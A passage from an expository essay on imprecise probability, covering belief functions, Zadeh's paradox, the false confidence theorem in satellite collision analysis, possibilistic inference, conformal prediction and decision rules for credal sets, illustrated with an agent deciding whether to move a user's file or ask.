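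If the bounds enclose an unknown probability, the first method is right, and Dempster's rule needs further justification. Smets (2013), in *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*, denies that the bounds enclose anything. In this model, a belief of 0.8 is just the amount of support the evidence gives. When the agent learns that some outcomes are impossible, the mass on each set moves to the outcomes in that set that are still possible. Smets argues that supposing an unknown probability exists "is in itself already an information".

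Smets illustrates the difference with an army camp. An officer picks one of three soldiers at random to guard one of three posts. Soldier 1 always goes to post 1 or post 2, soldier 2 may go to any post, and soldier 3 always goes to post 1. An attacker who knows this has a belief of 1/3 that the guard is at post 1, because only soldier 3 is sure to go there. The attacker then sees that post 2 is empty, so soldier 1's third of the mass moves from {1, 2} to {1}, and the belief in post 1 rises to 2/3.

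Updating every distribution gives a lower bound of only 1/2. Soldier 1 may be someone who would have chosen post 2. If so, finding post 2 empty rules out soldier 1 and leaves soldiers 2 and 3 equally likely, and soldier 2 may be at post 3. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected along these lines that anyone who uses Dempster's rule must explain why the observation doesn't change the soldiers' probabilities. Smets replies that the attacker has no probabilities for which post each soldier would choose, and so has no basis for changing the soldiers' probabilities.

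This reply is consistent, but it makes the number harder to use. Suppose soldier 1 always chooses post 2 and soldier 2 always chooses post 3. Over many nights when post 2 is empty, the guard will be at post 1 on only half, although the attacker's belief that the guard is there is 2/3 each time. The 2/3 would be safe in a different case Smets describes, where the soldiers know beforehand that post 2 is closed and soldier 1 has to choose post 1.

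On Smets's reading, "belief 0.8" does not mean that an agent is right at least four times in five, though a user will probably take it that way. Smets also criticizes people who read belief functions as bounds on a probability and then update them with Dempster's rule without justifying its use.

### Two doctors and a tumour

The best-known objection to belief functions comes from Zadeh. In his example, two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour, while the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. Each assigns 0 to the remaining disease.

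Every pair of diagnoses conflicts except tumour with tumour, to which Dempster's rule assigns 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The conflict K is therefore 0.9999, and dividing by 1 − K gives a belief in a tumour of 0.0001/0.0001 = 1, even though both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely.

However, ordinary probability can give the same answer. Both doctors assign mass only to single diseases, so their opinions are ordinary probability distributions. If the doctors started from the same even prior and their evidence is independent given the disease, the standard way to pool their opinions is to multiply the probabilities for each disease and rescale. The products are 0.99 × 0 = 0 for meningitis, 0 × 0.99 = 0 for concussion and 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for a tumour, which rescales to 1. The first doctor has completely ruled out concussion and the second has completely ruled out meningitis, so if both are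 right, the patient has a tumour.

The strange part is the assumption that two doctors who disagree so sharply are both completely reliable. Changing it even slightly changes the answer:

| Assumption about the doctors | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are fully reliable | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each gives 0.98 to their own diagnosis and 0.01 to each other disease | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.005 |
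| Each has a 10% chance of being uninformative | 0.47 to 0.52 | 0.47 to 0.52 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| At least one is right, but perhaps not both | 0 to 0.99 | 0 to 0.99 | 0 to 0.02 |

The second row uses ordinary probabilities, and the last two give belief and plausibility. The third row discounts unreliable sources before combining them, as described in *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022). The last row comes from the R Project's *Zadeh Example*, the documentation for a statistics package. The example follows Rolf Haenni's argument that the problem lay in how Zadeh modelled the situation, and it puts a mass of 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion", roughly what most people would conclude from the two opinions.

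*DSmT*, a paper on a rival way of combining evidence, objects that Haenni solved a modified example rather than the original, and that the answer doesn't depend on how small the two tumour figures are. Both objections are correct. Even if each doctor gave the tumour one chance in a million, combining their opinions would still make it certain. But multiplying ordinary probabilities has the same property, so the second objection gives no reason to prefer probability to belief functions.

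The rescaling step hides important information, because a belief of 1 in a tumour looks the same whether the doctors agreed or contradicted each other almost completely. Smets's version of the rule skips the rescaling and leaves the 0.9999 on the empty set, where a user can see it. An agent that combines reports should probably pass on the size of the conflict along with its conclusion.

In *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox*, Bychkova, Bychkov and colleagues (2025) argue that possibility theory avoids the problem and is therefore a better foundation for reliable AI. Their rule takes the smaller of the two doctors' possibilities for each disease. The first doctor's are 1 for meningitis, 0 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour, and the second's are 0, 1 and 0.01. The smaller values are 0, 0 and 0.01, so only a tumour remains possible. The largest possibility must be 1, so the 0.01 is rescaled to 1,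 and a tumour is again certain.

The paper instead reports the larger values, which are possibilities of 1, 1 and 0.01. These express a sensible conclusion, but taking the larger value amounts to assuming that at least one doctor is right, as in the last row of the table. The conclusion comes from that assumption, whichever theory the agent uses.

### A prior over unknown chances

Probabilists have a strong reply, which is that an agent that doesn't know how to divide the 0.8 can spread a probability distribution over the possible divisions. Let t be the chance that this user means "move it" by "sort out", given that deletion is forbidden. If every value of t from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average is one half, and (b) and (c) get 0.4 each. These are the same numbers as before, but the distribution over t also represents how little evidence the agent has for them.

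This affects how the agent learns. Suppose it discovers one earlier request, made under the same conditions, in which the user wanted the file moved. The average of t rises to 2/3, and the probability of (b) rises from 0.4 to 0.53. An agent that already knew from hundreds of requests that t was 1/2 would stay at about 0.4. So a second-order distribution captures the difference between a probability backed by a lot of evidence and one backed by almost none.

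It doesn't even require a new kind of probability. Henry Kyburg argued in *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) that a single joint distribution can always replace second-order probabilities. In this case, the distribution would be over t and what the user authorised. Judea Pearl similarly argued in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) that a model that supplies a probability already contains the information about how accurate that probability is.

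This reply weakens the common claim in machine learning that a single distribution can't express what a learner doesn't know about its own predictions. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) introduces credal sets on those grounds. The claim is true of a distribution over outcomes alone, but a joint distribution over outcomes and the unknown quantities behind them can express this uncertainty.

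Defenders of imprecision answer that the second-order distribution still commits an ignorant agent to opinions that are too definite. If an agent knows nothing about a coin and treats every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it must assign a probability of exactly 1/101 to getting 100 heads in 100 tosses, and the same probability to every other number of heads.

Treating all values as equally likely isn't neutral either, because the result depends on how the quantity is described. If t is the chance of heads, then t² is the chance of two heads in a row, and anyone who knows one knows the other. But the probability that t² is below 0.25 is 50% if every value of t is equally likely, and 25% if every value of t² is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Jake Chandler with the general argument that no single distribution can treat equal ranges alike under both descriptions.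 The set of all distributions can treat them alike under both.

A Bayesian can reply that the agent surely knows something about coins and that the right prior should reflect it. This is convincing for coins but less so for the undated note, where the agent would need a reason for each feature of its prior over t. Having to choose some prior is not a reason to choose a particular one. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) makes the general point that a set only separates plausible models from implausible ones, whereas distributions "always involve additional assumptions".

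The extra information in a second-order distribution also disappears when the agent makes a single choice by expected value. It then uses only the average,

p*(X) = the sum of μ(p) × p(X) over the candidate distributions p,

where μ(p) is the second-order probability of p. Moving the file is acceptable with probability 0.6, exactly as if the agent had known that the even split was correct. The second-order distribution can still show that asking the user would be worthwhile, since it predicts how much the agent would learn. But it can't justify treating a well-supported 0.6 differently from an unsupported one when no further information is available.

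Another worry is regress. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) asks why an agent that is uncertain about the right distribution should be certain about the probability of each distribution, when a small error at the higher level can change a decision just as easily. A similar question arises for sets of probabilities, because they have exact boundaries. The agent's 0.8 was a judgement, and it could as well have been 0.79. In machine learning, the designer of a credal set may have to pick a cutoff for how well a model must fit the data to be included, and as the cutoff rises, the set shrinks from every distribution to a single best guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers pragmatically that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its purpose requires.

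Sets of probabilities have another drawback that second-order distributions avoid. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the agent has no idea which. If the agent starts from even odds, three heads in a row raise the probability that it is the 90% coin to about 99.9%. But if the agent starts with the full range of probabilities from 0 to 1, the range is still 0 to 1 after three heads, or after three thousand, because the set includes distributions that give the 90% coin a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and these don't change as heads come in. Walley accepted this as a harmless consequence of complete ignorance and recommended starting from a slightly narrower range. If the range starts at 0.01 to 0.99, three heads raise the lower bound to 0.88. The agent can then learn, but its evidence supports the choice of 0.01 no better than it would have supported even odds.

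## Can probabilities mislead when there is no prior information?

An agent without prior information can still collect data. Statisticians often turn the data into probabilities by starting from a default prior, for example one that treats all values as equally likely. A default prior builds in more information than the agent has, and it can make the agent confidently wrong about the same question again and again. Satellite collision warnings are the best-known example.

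### Satellites on a collision course

Analysts use noisy tracking data to estimate how closely two satellites will pass, and calculate the probability that they will collide. *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) reports that the major centres, including NASA's, compare this probability with a threshold to decide whether a satellite should move.

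The usual calculation treats the satellites as spheres that collide if their centres pass within their combined radius R. Suppose R is 20 metres and the best estimate is a direct hit. If the tracking error has standard deviation S along each of the two relevant axes, the collision probability is

1 − exp(−R²/2S²).

A tracking error of 200 metres gives a collision probability of about 0.005, and an error of 2,000 metres gives about 0.00005. Worse tracking makes a collision look a hundred times less likely, although the best estimate is still a direct hit. Because probabilities are additive, the agent must also become more confident of a safe pass, from 99.5% to 99.995%.

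Less accurate tracking data can lower the calculated probability that two satellites will collide, an effect engineers call probability dilution. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) point out in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that when the error in the satellites' estimated positions is ten times their combined radius, an analyst will always calculate at least 99.5% confidence in a safe pass, even if they are on a collision course. Larger ratios are normal in practice.

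A lower alarm threshold helps only if the error is not too large. NASA's analysts treated probabilities above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that an analyst using that threshold would detect 91.2% of head-on collisions when the error is 10 times the combined radius, and 64.8% when it is 20 times. The analyst would detect none when the error is above about 34 times the combined radius, or 675 metres in the example.

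Dilution would make sense if the satellites' actual paths varied. A satellite on a collision course with a faulty thruster that pushes it in a random direction is safer if the pushes are stronger. But tracking a satellite with a worse radar doesn't change its path. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, compare poor tracking to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park, where they probably aren't next to each other but nobody has checked.

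### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues proved that the problem extends far beyond satellites. Their theorem is about methods that turn each possible data set x into a probability distribution for an unknown θ, which consists of one or more real numbers. It has two conditions:

- For every data set, the distribution has a density f_x, so the probability of a region is the integral of f_x over it.
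- Whatever the true θ is, f_x has a finite upper limit for almost all the data sets that could arise.

Then for any true θ, and any α and p strictly between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ and for which

Pr_θ(the method gives A a probability of at least 1 − α) ≥ p.

Pr_θ is the long-run frequency over repeated data sets when θ is the true value. For instance, with α = 0.01 and p = 0.99, there is a false statement that the method gives at least 99% probability in at least 99% of data sets.

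The proof uses a height η that the density stays below in at least a share p of data sets, and a region B around θ with volume α/η. In those data sets, the probability of B is at most η × α/η = α. By additivity, the false statement that θ lies outside B has probability at least 1 − α.

For example, suppose a thermometer's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 degree. With a flat prior, the posterior density of the temperature never exceeds 0.4 per degree. An interval 0.1 degrees wide around the true temperature therefore never gets more than 4% probability, and the false statement that the temperature is outside it always gets at least 96%.

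The theorem doesn't apply directly to the shared folder, where the agent has three separate options and can't draw ever smaller regions around the true one.

An obvious objection is that the proof relies on trivial statements. The belief that an unknown number lies outside a particular tiny interval is nearly always right, and only someone who already knew the number could pick the interval that makes it false. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, concedes that some of the affected hypotheses are trivial and that their existence may not be a serious concern. The theorem matters in practice only if it affects questions people actually ask.

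### Ratios, distances and other curved questions

*Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) gives an example with a regression line, y = β₀ + β₁x plus noise. The true intercept is 0.3, the true slope is 0.1 and the noise has variance 1. The line therefore crosses zero at x = −3, and the hypothesis that it crosses above −1 is false. Martin simulated 1,000 data sets of 25 points each, with x between −2 and 2, and applied a standard default prior to each. The resulting posterior very often assigned the false hypothesis a high probability, whatever cutoff counted as high.

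The trouble arises because the slope is hard to estimate. The estimate's typical error is about 0.17, larger than the slope itself, so the agent often can't tell from the data whether the line rises or falls. A falling line with a positive intercept crosses zero at a positive x, so all the probability the agent gives to such lines counts towards the false hypothesis.

Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, found similar problems with products and ratios. In one simulation, two averages had true values of 0.1 and 0.01, so their ratio was 10. With 100 observations of each and noise of standard deviation 1, the calculated probability that the ratio was between 6 and 14 was at most 5% in more than 80% of data sets. This low probability seems reasonable, because the data barely distinguish the second average from zero and the ratio could therefore be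 almost anything. But the remaining probability of at least 95% should not be read as evidence that the ratio is outside that range.

*Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (Martin, 2024) partly explains the pattern. Suppose the data give a normally distributed estimate of a point on a plane, and the agent uses a flat prior. For any straight line through the true point, the hypothesis that the point lies strictly to one side of the line is false. This hypothesis gets a probability above 95% in exactly 5% of data sets, which is an acceptable error rate.

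With a circle through the true point instead of a line, the false hypothesis is that the point lies outside the circle. This region contains everything on the far side of a tangent line, plus more area around the circle, so its probability is always higher than that of the straight-sided region and exceeds 95% too often. If the circle has a radius of 1 and the error is also 1 along each axis, the false hypothesis always has a probability above 60%. "The satellites will miss each other" is a hypothesis of this kind, because the positions that lead to a collision form a disc.

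The argument works for the outside of any convex region with a curved boundary. It shows that a false hypothesis gets high probabilities more often than it should, but not how much more often. It also requires the true point to be on the boundary. Martin conjectures that all non-linear hypotheses are affected at least mildly.

### A distribution built for one question

The fault may lie with the Bayesian calculation rather than with probability itself. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, argue that the calculation goes wrong when it converts a distribution for the satellites' relative position into one for the distance between them. They instead derive a "confidence distribution" for the distance directly from how its estimates vary when tracking is repeated. They tested both methods on satellites that would only just collide, with a true distance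 of 1.99 and a combined radius of 2. As the noise increased, the Bayesian probability of a miss kept rising. The confidence distribution gave a miss more than 95% confidence in only about 5% of data sets. Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, also report that the usual collision probability can be badly biased, but that very accurate conclusions about the miss distance are possible.

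*Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Martin, Balch and Ferson, 2021) answered with a counterexample. If the true distance is 2, the statement "the distance is at most 1.5 or at least 2.5" is false, but the confidence distribution tends to give it high confidence. The distribution works for the operator's question, whether the distance is below a certain limit, but the theorem still applies if someone uses the distribution as a full probability distribution.

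### Every truth, or the average over a prior

A Bayesian can reply that the probabilities are accurate if the prior is accurate. Suppose satellites' relative positions at closest approach really are spread evenly over a huge area. About 50 of every million encounters with a calculated collision probability of 0.00005 will end in a collision, so the forecasts are well calibrated. But the analyst was 99.995% confident of a safe pass before each of those 50 collisions.

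Balch and colleagues judge a method by cases like the 50. For every possible truth, they want the method to mislead people only rarely when that truth holds. The Bayesian judges it by the whole million and wants it to be reliable on average over the prior. A method can meet either standard and fail the other, so the theorem doesn't refute a Bayesian who cares only about the average.

But the Bayesian standard depends on having the right prior. Morris, Hejduk and Newman note in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that the usual calculation treats all relative positions on an infinite plane as equally likely. That isn't a proper probability distribution, and having no reason to favour one position over another doesn't make them equally frequent.

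Analysts could estimate the prior from past encounters instead. Morris and colleagues tried this with records from the Hubble Space Telescope, but the fit was so poor that they suspected an error in their implementation. More basically, most past encounters were at fairly large distances, so they provide little information about how often satellites nearly collide. Where reliable frequencies exist, an agent should use them. Balch and colleagues themselves allow that a posterior based on such frequencies may count as an ordinary frequency, not just a degree of belief.

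### From a likelihood to a possibility contour

Balch and colleagues propose a standard called validity. A method is valid if, for every α, it assigns a belief of 1 − α or more to any given false hypothesis in at most a fraction α of data sets. For example, it would assign a belief of at least 95% to a given false hypothesis in at most 5% of data sets. The theorem implies that an additive method of the kind it covers can't be valid, but dropping additivity isn't enough to make a method valid, since the method could be only very slightly non-additive.

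Martin's possibilistic inferential model achieves validity without a prior. It has four steps:

1. For each value θ, calculate its likelihood, which is how probable the observed data z would be if θ were true.
2. Divide by the highest likelihood of any value. The result is the relative likelihood R(z, θ), which is 1 for the value that fits best.
3. For each θ, imagine repeating the study with θ as the true value. Calculate how often its relative likelihood would be as low as the observed one, or lower: π_z(θ) = P_θ{R(Z, θ) ≤ R(z, θ)}.
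4. Treat π_z as a set of possibility degrees, called a possibility contour, and derive the possibility and necessity of any hypothesis from it in the usual way.

The relative likelihoods from step 2 could already serve as possibility degrees, but they would come with no control over errors. Step 3 provides the guarantee that, for every θ and every α,

P_θ{π_Z(θ) ≤ α} ≤ α.

Validity follows because, if a hypothesis is false, the true value satisfies its negation, so the negation is at least as possible as the true value. The hypothesis can then have a necessity of 1 − α or more only if the true value has a possibility of α or less, which happens in at most a fraction α of data sets. That event is the same for every false hypothesis, so the guarantee holds even if someone chooses the hypothesis after seeing the data.

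The guarantee applies to samples of any size, but it assumes that the statistical model behind the likelihood is correct.

### One measurement of a normal mean

Suppose a single measurement of θ has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, and the result is 2. The relative likelihood falls as θ moves away from 2, so step 3 asks how often an error would be at least as large as the distance between θ and 2:

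π(θ) = 2 × (1 − Φ(|2 − θ|)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is the ordinary two-sided p-value for θ. It equals 1 at θ = 2, about 0.32 at 1 and about 0.05 at 0.

| Hypothesis | Probability with a flat prior | Necessity | Possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ is above 0 | 0.977 | 0.954 | 1 |
| θ is between 1 and 3 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 1 |
| θ is above 2.5 | 0.309 | 0 | 0.617 |
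| θ is outside 1.9 to 2.1 | 0.920 | 0 | 0.920 |

The last row shows how the model avoids false confidence. Suppose θ is 2, so the hypothesis is false. The flat-prior method gives the hypothesis a probability of at least 0.92 whatever the measurement. The model gives it a necessity of at least 0.92 in at most 8% of cases.

For the satellites, with a tracking error of 2,000 metres and an estimated direct hit, the model assigns a collision a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0.00005. The usual calculation gave a safe pass a probability of 99.995%, but the model gives it a necessity of 0, so the analyst can see that the data provide no evidence of safety.

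### More manoeuvres and more computing

This protection makes the conclusions less precise. Always reporting complete ignorance would also be valid, but Martin's model is much more informative. Under standard conditions and with large samples, its contour becomes as narrow as the best classical methods allow. With a single measurement, though, the necessity of "θ is above 0" is still lower than its flat-prior probability.

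Acting on the possibility of a collision would require satellite operators to make extra manoeuvres. Suppose an operator moves a satellite whenever that possibility exceeds 0.0001. With an error of 2,000 metres, it would have to move the satellite for any estimated miss of less than about 8.6 kilometres. Morris and colleagues examined a similar test based on p-values. It would detect 99.99% of direct hits, but early figures suggest that it would require about eight times as many manoeuvres as the current method, which uses a probability threshold of 0.0001. The current method would detect an average of only 39% of direct hits for one NASA satellite and about 70% for two others. They add that a p-value threshold of 0.1 or higher could match or exceed the current method's performance, so operators can choose a less demanding guarantee.

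Balch and colleagues suggest drawing a region of uncertainty around each of two satellites and moving one whenever the regions overlap. If each region has 99.9% confidence, operators would fail to act on at most about 0.23% of impending collisions. Hejduk and colleagues tested a related rule on about 11,000 past encounters and found that it would have required 6 to 10 times as many manoeuvres as the usual threshold. They argue that operators should move a satellite only when the data clearly show danger, because manoeuvres carry their own risks and about 95% of potential collisions involve debris too small to track. That policy is reasonable when resources are limited, but a low collision probability based on poor data is still not evidence of safety.

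The contour can also be slow to compute. The basic method simulates many data sets for each candidate value of θ. If θ consists of five unknown numbers, each with 100 candidate values, the method must run simulations at 10 billion points. Martin describes faster approximations, including a simple formula that is often accurate even for fairly small samples, but problems with many unknowns remain difficult.

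Unknowns that are not part of the question cause further trouble. When a question is about the mean and the spread is also unknown, the simplest rule gives each mean the highest possibility it has with any spread. This preserves validity but makes the contour wider than necessary. A better rule finds the best-fitting spread for each mean before carrying out step 3. For Charles Darwin's height measurements of 15 pairs of plants, this rule gives an average difference of zero a possibility of about 0.05, which equals the p-value from the usual t-test. This rule also becomes less precise when there are many extra unknowns.

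### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets an agent predict its next observation without assuming a particular statistical model. It compares each candidate value with past cases.

Suppose an agent has a fixed formula for forecasting how long a backup will take, and its last nine forecasts were off by 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12 minutes. To assess a candidate time that is 7 minutes from the next forecast, the agent adds 7 to the list. Three of the ten errors (7, 8 and 12) are at least 7 minutes, so the candidate scores 0.3. The times that score above 0.2 are those within 8 minutes of the forecast, and this range will contain the actual time with a probability of at least 80%.

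The guarantee requires the past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that the actual time gets 0.2 or less is at most 20%. The errors don't need to follow a normal or any other known distribution.

People usually report only the resulting range, but the scores for all the candidates form a possibility contour, which the agent can also use to assess other events. In this example, a time equal to the forecast gets a score of 1. Being more than 10 minutes late has possibility 0.2, so being no more than 10 minutes late has necessity 0.8. Martin derives the standard conformal formula from an inferential model by treating the entire unknown distribution as something to eliminate, so reading the scores as possibilities doesn't change the prediction ranges.

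With nine past errors, no candidate time can get less than 0.1, so a 95% range would include every possible time. The agent would need at least 19 past errors to narrow it. The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. If one backup in ten is large, an 80% range could fail for nearly every large backup and still be right often enough overall. And if someone replaces the storage system, the old errors may no longer be exchangeable with the new ones, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

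## How should an agent choose and learn without a single probability?

An agent with one probability distribution can choose the option with the highest expected value. With a credal set, each option has a range of expected values, and the ranges often overlap. The agent then needs another rule for choosing, and that rule must still work as new evidence arrives. Defenders of the strong thesis have argued that rational choice requires a single distribution and that the other rules fail in practice.

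### Savage's theorem

The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard argument for the first claim in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). It starts from choices, not beliefs. An act gives an outcome for every state of the world, and Savage laid down seven postulates about an agent's preferences among acts. If the agent satisfies all seven, it chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility, and only one probability distribution fits its choices. Two of the postulates matter most here:

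- P1: the agent can rank any two acts (or is indifferent between them), and its rankings never run in a circle.
- P2, often called the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcome in some states, the agent's preference between them doesn't depend on what that shared outcome is.

The probabilities come from bets, with A counting as more probable than B if the agent would rather win a prize on A than on B. By P2, this ranking stays the same when we add to both A and B an event that overlaps neither, which is additivity without numbers. Another postulate lets the agent divide the world into as many small events as it likes, for example by tossing a coin many times. Comparing A with groups of these small events gives A a numerical probability.

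The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that the derived probabilities need not be what the agent believes. The theorem describes choices that satisfy the postulates, so a defender of the strong thesis must also show that rational agents have to satisfy them. There is a good case that they have to satisfy P2, because Baccelli and Hartmann prove that it is equivalent to a dominance condition. That condition is related to the rule against choosing an option when another is better however things turn out.

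### Ellsberg's urn

Many thoughtful people reject P2 in a simple case that the American analyst Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | 0 | 0 | $33 |
| II | 0 | $100 | 0 | $0 to $67 |
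| III | $100 | 0 | $100 | $33 to $100 |
| IV | 0 | $100 | $100 | $67 |

People often prefer bet I to bet II, and bet IV to bet III. The first preference requires red to be more probable than black. The second requires "black or yellow" to be more probable than "red or yellow", and so black to be more probable than red. No probability distribution satisfies both. The choices violate P2 because the two bets in each pair have the same payoff for yellow, and the pairs differ only in what that payoff is.

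In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) called this behaviour "deliberate and orderly". People who choose this way act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, though they don't expect the worst. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many experiments have found the pattern, but some suggest that it is rarer than researchers usually assume. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain it as a habit from ordinary life, where a person who offers a bet may have rigged the odds. Even if they are right, that doesn't settle whether people would be wrong to stand by their choices when nobody has rigged the urn.

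### Rules for a credal set

Several rules allow Ellsberg's choices:

- Maxmin, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from a weakened set of postulates in 1989: choose the option whose lowest expected value over the credal set is highest.
- Choquet expected utility, also from Schmeidler: use a capacity v in place of a probability. Start with the option's worst payoff, then add each step up to a better payoff, multiplied by the capacity of the event that the agent gets at least that much.
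- Maximality: an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.
- E-admissibility: an option is permissible only if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set.

*Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) credits maximality to Walley and E-admissibility to Levi. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares these two rules and maxmin with several others.

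In the urn, the lowest expected payoffs of the four bets are $33, $0, $33 and $67, so maxmin requires Ellsberg's choices. Choquet expected utility with the lower probabilities as the capacity also requires them. Maximality and E-admissibility permit them, but also the opposite choices.

Maxmin and Choquet expected utility rank every pair of options, as Savage's P1 requires, but violate his P2. An agent that prefers one option to another only when it has higher expected utility under every distribution the agent considers satisfies P2, but violates P1 because it leaves many pairs unranked.

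### Moving the file or asking

Suppose moving the file in the shared folder is worth 2 if the user authorised only a move (b), −1 if they authorised neither action (c), and 0 if they authorised deletion (a). Asking is worth 0.1 in every case. If the agent divides the 0.8 evenly between b and c, moving the file has an expected value of 0.4 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the agent moves it. Over the credal set, the expected value of moving runs from −1 to 2. The maxmin agent asks, because the lowest expected value of moving is −1 and asking is always worth 0.1.

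The Choquet value of moving is

−1 + 1 × v(a or b) + 2 × v(b).

With the single distribution this gives −1 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 0.4, the ordinary expected value. With the lower probabilities, both capacities are 0, so the value is −1, as under maxmin.

The two rules always agree when the capacity is a belief function and the credal set contains every distribution that respects it, but they can differ for other sets. Suppose the agent also learns that (b) is at least as likely as (c). Then the lower probability of (b) is 0.4 and that of "a or b" is 0.5. The Choquet value rises to 0.3, while the lowest expected value is 0.4. The Choquet value is lower because it combines two lower probabilities that no single distribution in the set has together.

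We need a third option to distinguish maximality from E-admissibility. This option, leaving the file alone, is worth 2 if (c) is true, −1 if (b) is true and 0 if (a) is true. The last row of this table uses another rule, minimax regret. Under each distribution in the set, we calculate how far an option's expected value falls below that of the best option. The option's regret is the largest of these shortfalls, and the agent picks the option with the smallest regret.

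| Rule | Choice between moving and asking | Choice when the agent may also leave the file |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value with an even split | move | move or leave |
| Maxmin | ask | ask |
| Choquet with lower probabilities | ask | ask |
| Maximality | either | any of the three |
| E-admissibility | either | move or leave |
| Minimax regret | move | ask |

Under every distribution, at least one of moving and leaving has an expected value of 0.4 or more, so asking is never the best of the three options and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits asking because no single alternative beats it under all the distributions. Under minimax regret, the agent switches from moving to asking when leaving is added as a third option, even though it doesn't choose leaving.

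Maxmin also gives an odd result. Tossing a coin to decide between moving the file and leaving it is worth 0.5 on average if (b) or (c) is true and 0 if (a) is, so its expected value is at least 0.4 under every distribution. A maxmin agent would therefore toss the coin rather than ask, which is worth 0.1. An agent shouldn't treat someone's file that way, which suggests that 0.1 is too low a value for asking, since the answer would let the agent do what the user wants.

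### Elga's two bets

Elga argued in 2010 that no rule for credal sets is satisfactory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his example, someone offers two bets in succession to an agent that knows nothing about a coin's bias. Bet A loses 10 if the coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails. Bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5. But if the agent's probability for heads runs from 0 to 1, each bet has an expected value of anything from −10 to 15, and a maxmin agent that considers the bets one at a time refuses both. An agent with a single probability would always accept at least one, because bet A is favourable whenever the probability of heads is below 0.6 and bet B is favourable whenever it is above 0.4.

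Ellsberg's choices have a similar weakness. Suppose someone holds bets II and III on the same draw, and would pay $1 to exchange II for I and another $1 to exchange III for IV. Bets II and III together pay $100 whatever colour is drawn, and so do I and IV, so the person would spend $2 without changing the payoff.

The usual reply is that the agent should compare whole plans. The worst result is 5 from taking both of Elga's bets, 0 from taking neither, and −10 from taking only one. A maxmin agent that knows both bets are coming therefore plans to take both. It will also keep to the plan, because once it has taken A, adding B raises its worst result from −10 to 5. Elga has acknowledged in an erratum that some rules forbid refusing both. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend even rules that permit refusing both. They argue that Elga's reasoning would equally show that any two goods can be compared,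 which seems too strong.

Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* that an agent that compares plans must remember its past choices to judge how the next one fits with them. An agent that updates a single probability in the standard way avoids sure losses even if it has forgotten every earlier bet. This difference matters in practice for software that may lose its record of past actions. Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud have designed new rules for such cases, but Bradley argues in *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories* that it is hard to make sense of Ellsberg-style caution over time under any of them.

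### The complete class theorem

Refusing both bets is inadmissible, which means that another strategy does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s that admissible strategies are closely tied to probabilities. For finitely many states and options, and an agent that may choose at random among its options, his complete class theorem has a simple form:

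- Every admissible strategy has the highest expected value under some probability distribution over the states.
- Any strategy that has the highest expected value under a distribution giving every state a positive probability is admissible.

The first part has a geometric proof. Each strategy is a point in space whose coordinates are its payoffs in each state. Choosing at random between two strategies gives the points on the line between them, so the points form a convex shape. An admissible strategy lies on the part of the surface where no payoff can rise unless another falls. A plane can touch the shape there without cutting into it, and the plane's tilt gives each state a weight that is never negative. These weights, scaled to add up to 1, are the distribution.

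The theorem shows only that an agent which never passes up a sure gain acts in each problem as some user of probabilities might. The agent need not believe the matching distribution or use it in the next problem. With all three options open, asking about the file is admissible, since it has the best outcome if (a) is true. But it has the highest expected value only under distributions that give deletion a probability of at least 0.8, and the agent's evidence limits that probability to 0.2. Anthony DiGiovanni concludes in *Should you go with your best guess?* that Dutch books and complete class theorems put only "very weak constraints" on degrees of belief, which seems right. Elga's bets are a problem for an agent that considers bets one at a time, but the theorem doesn't rule out a maxmin agent that plans ahead and takes both.

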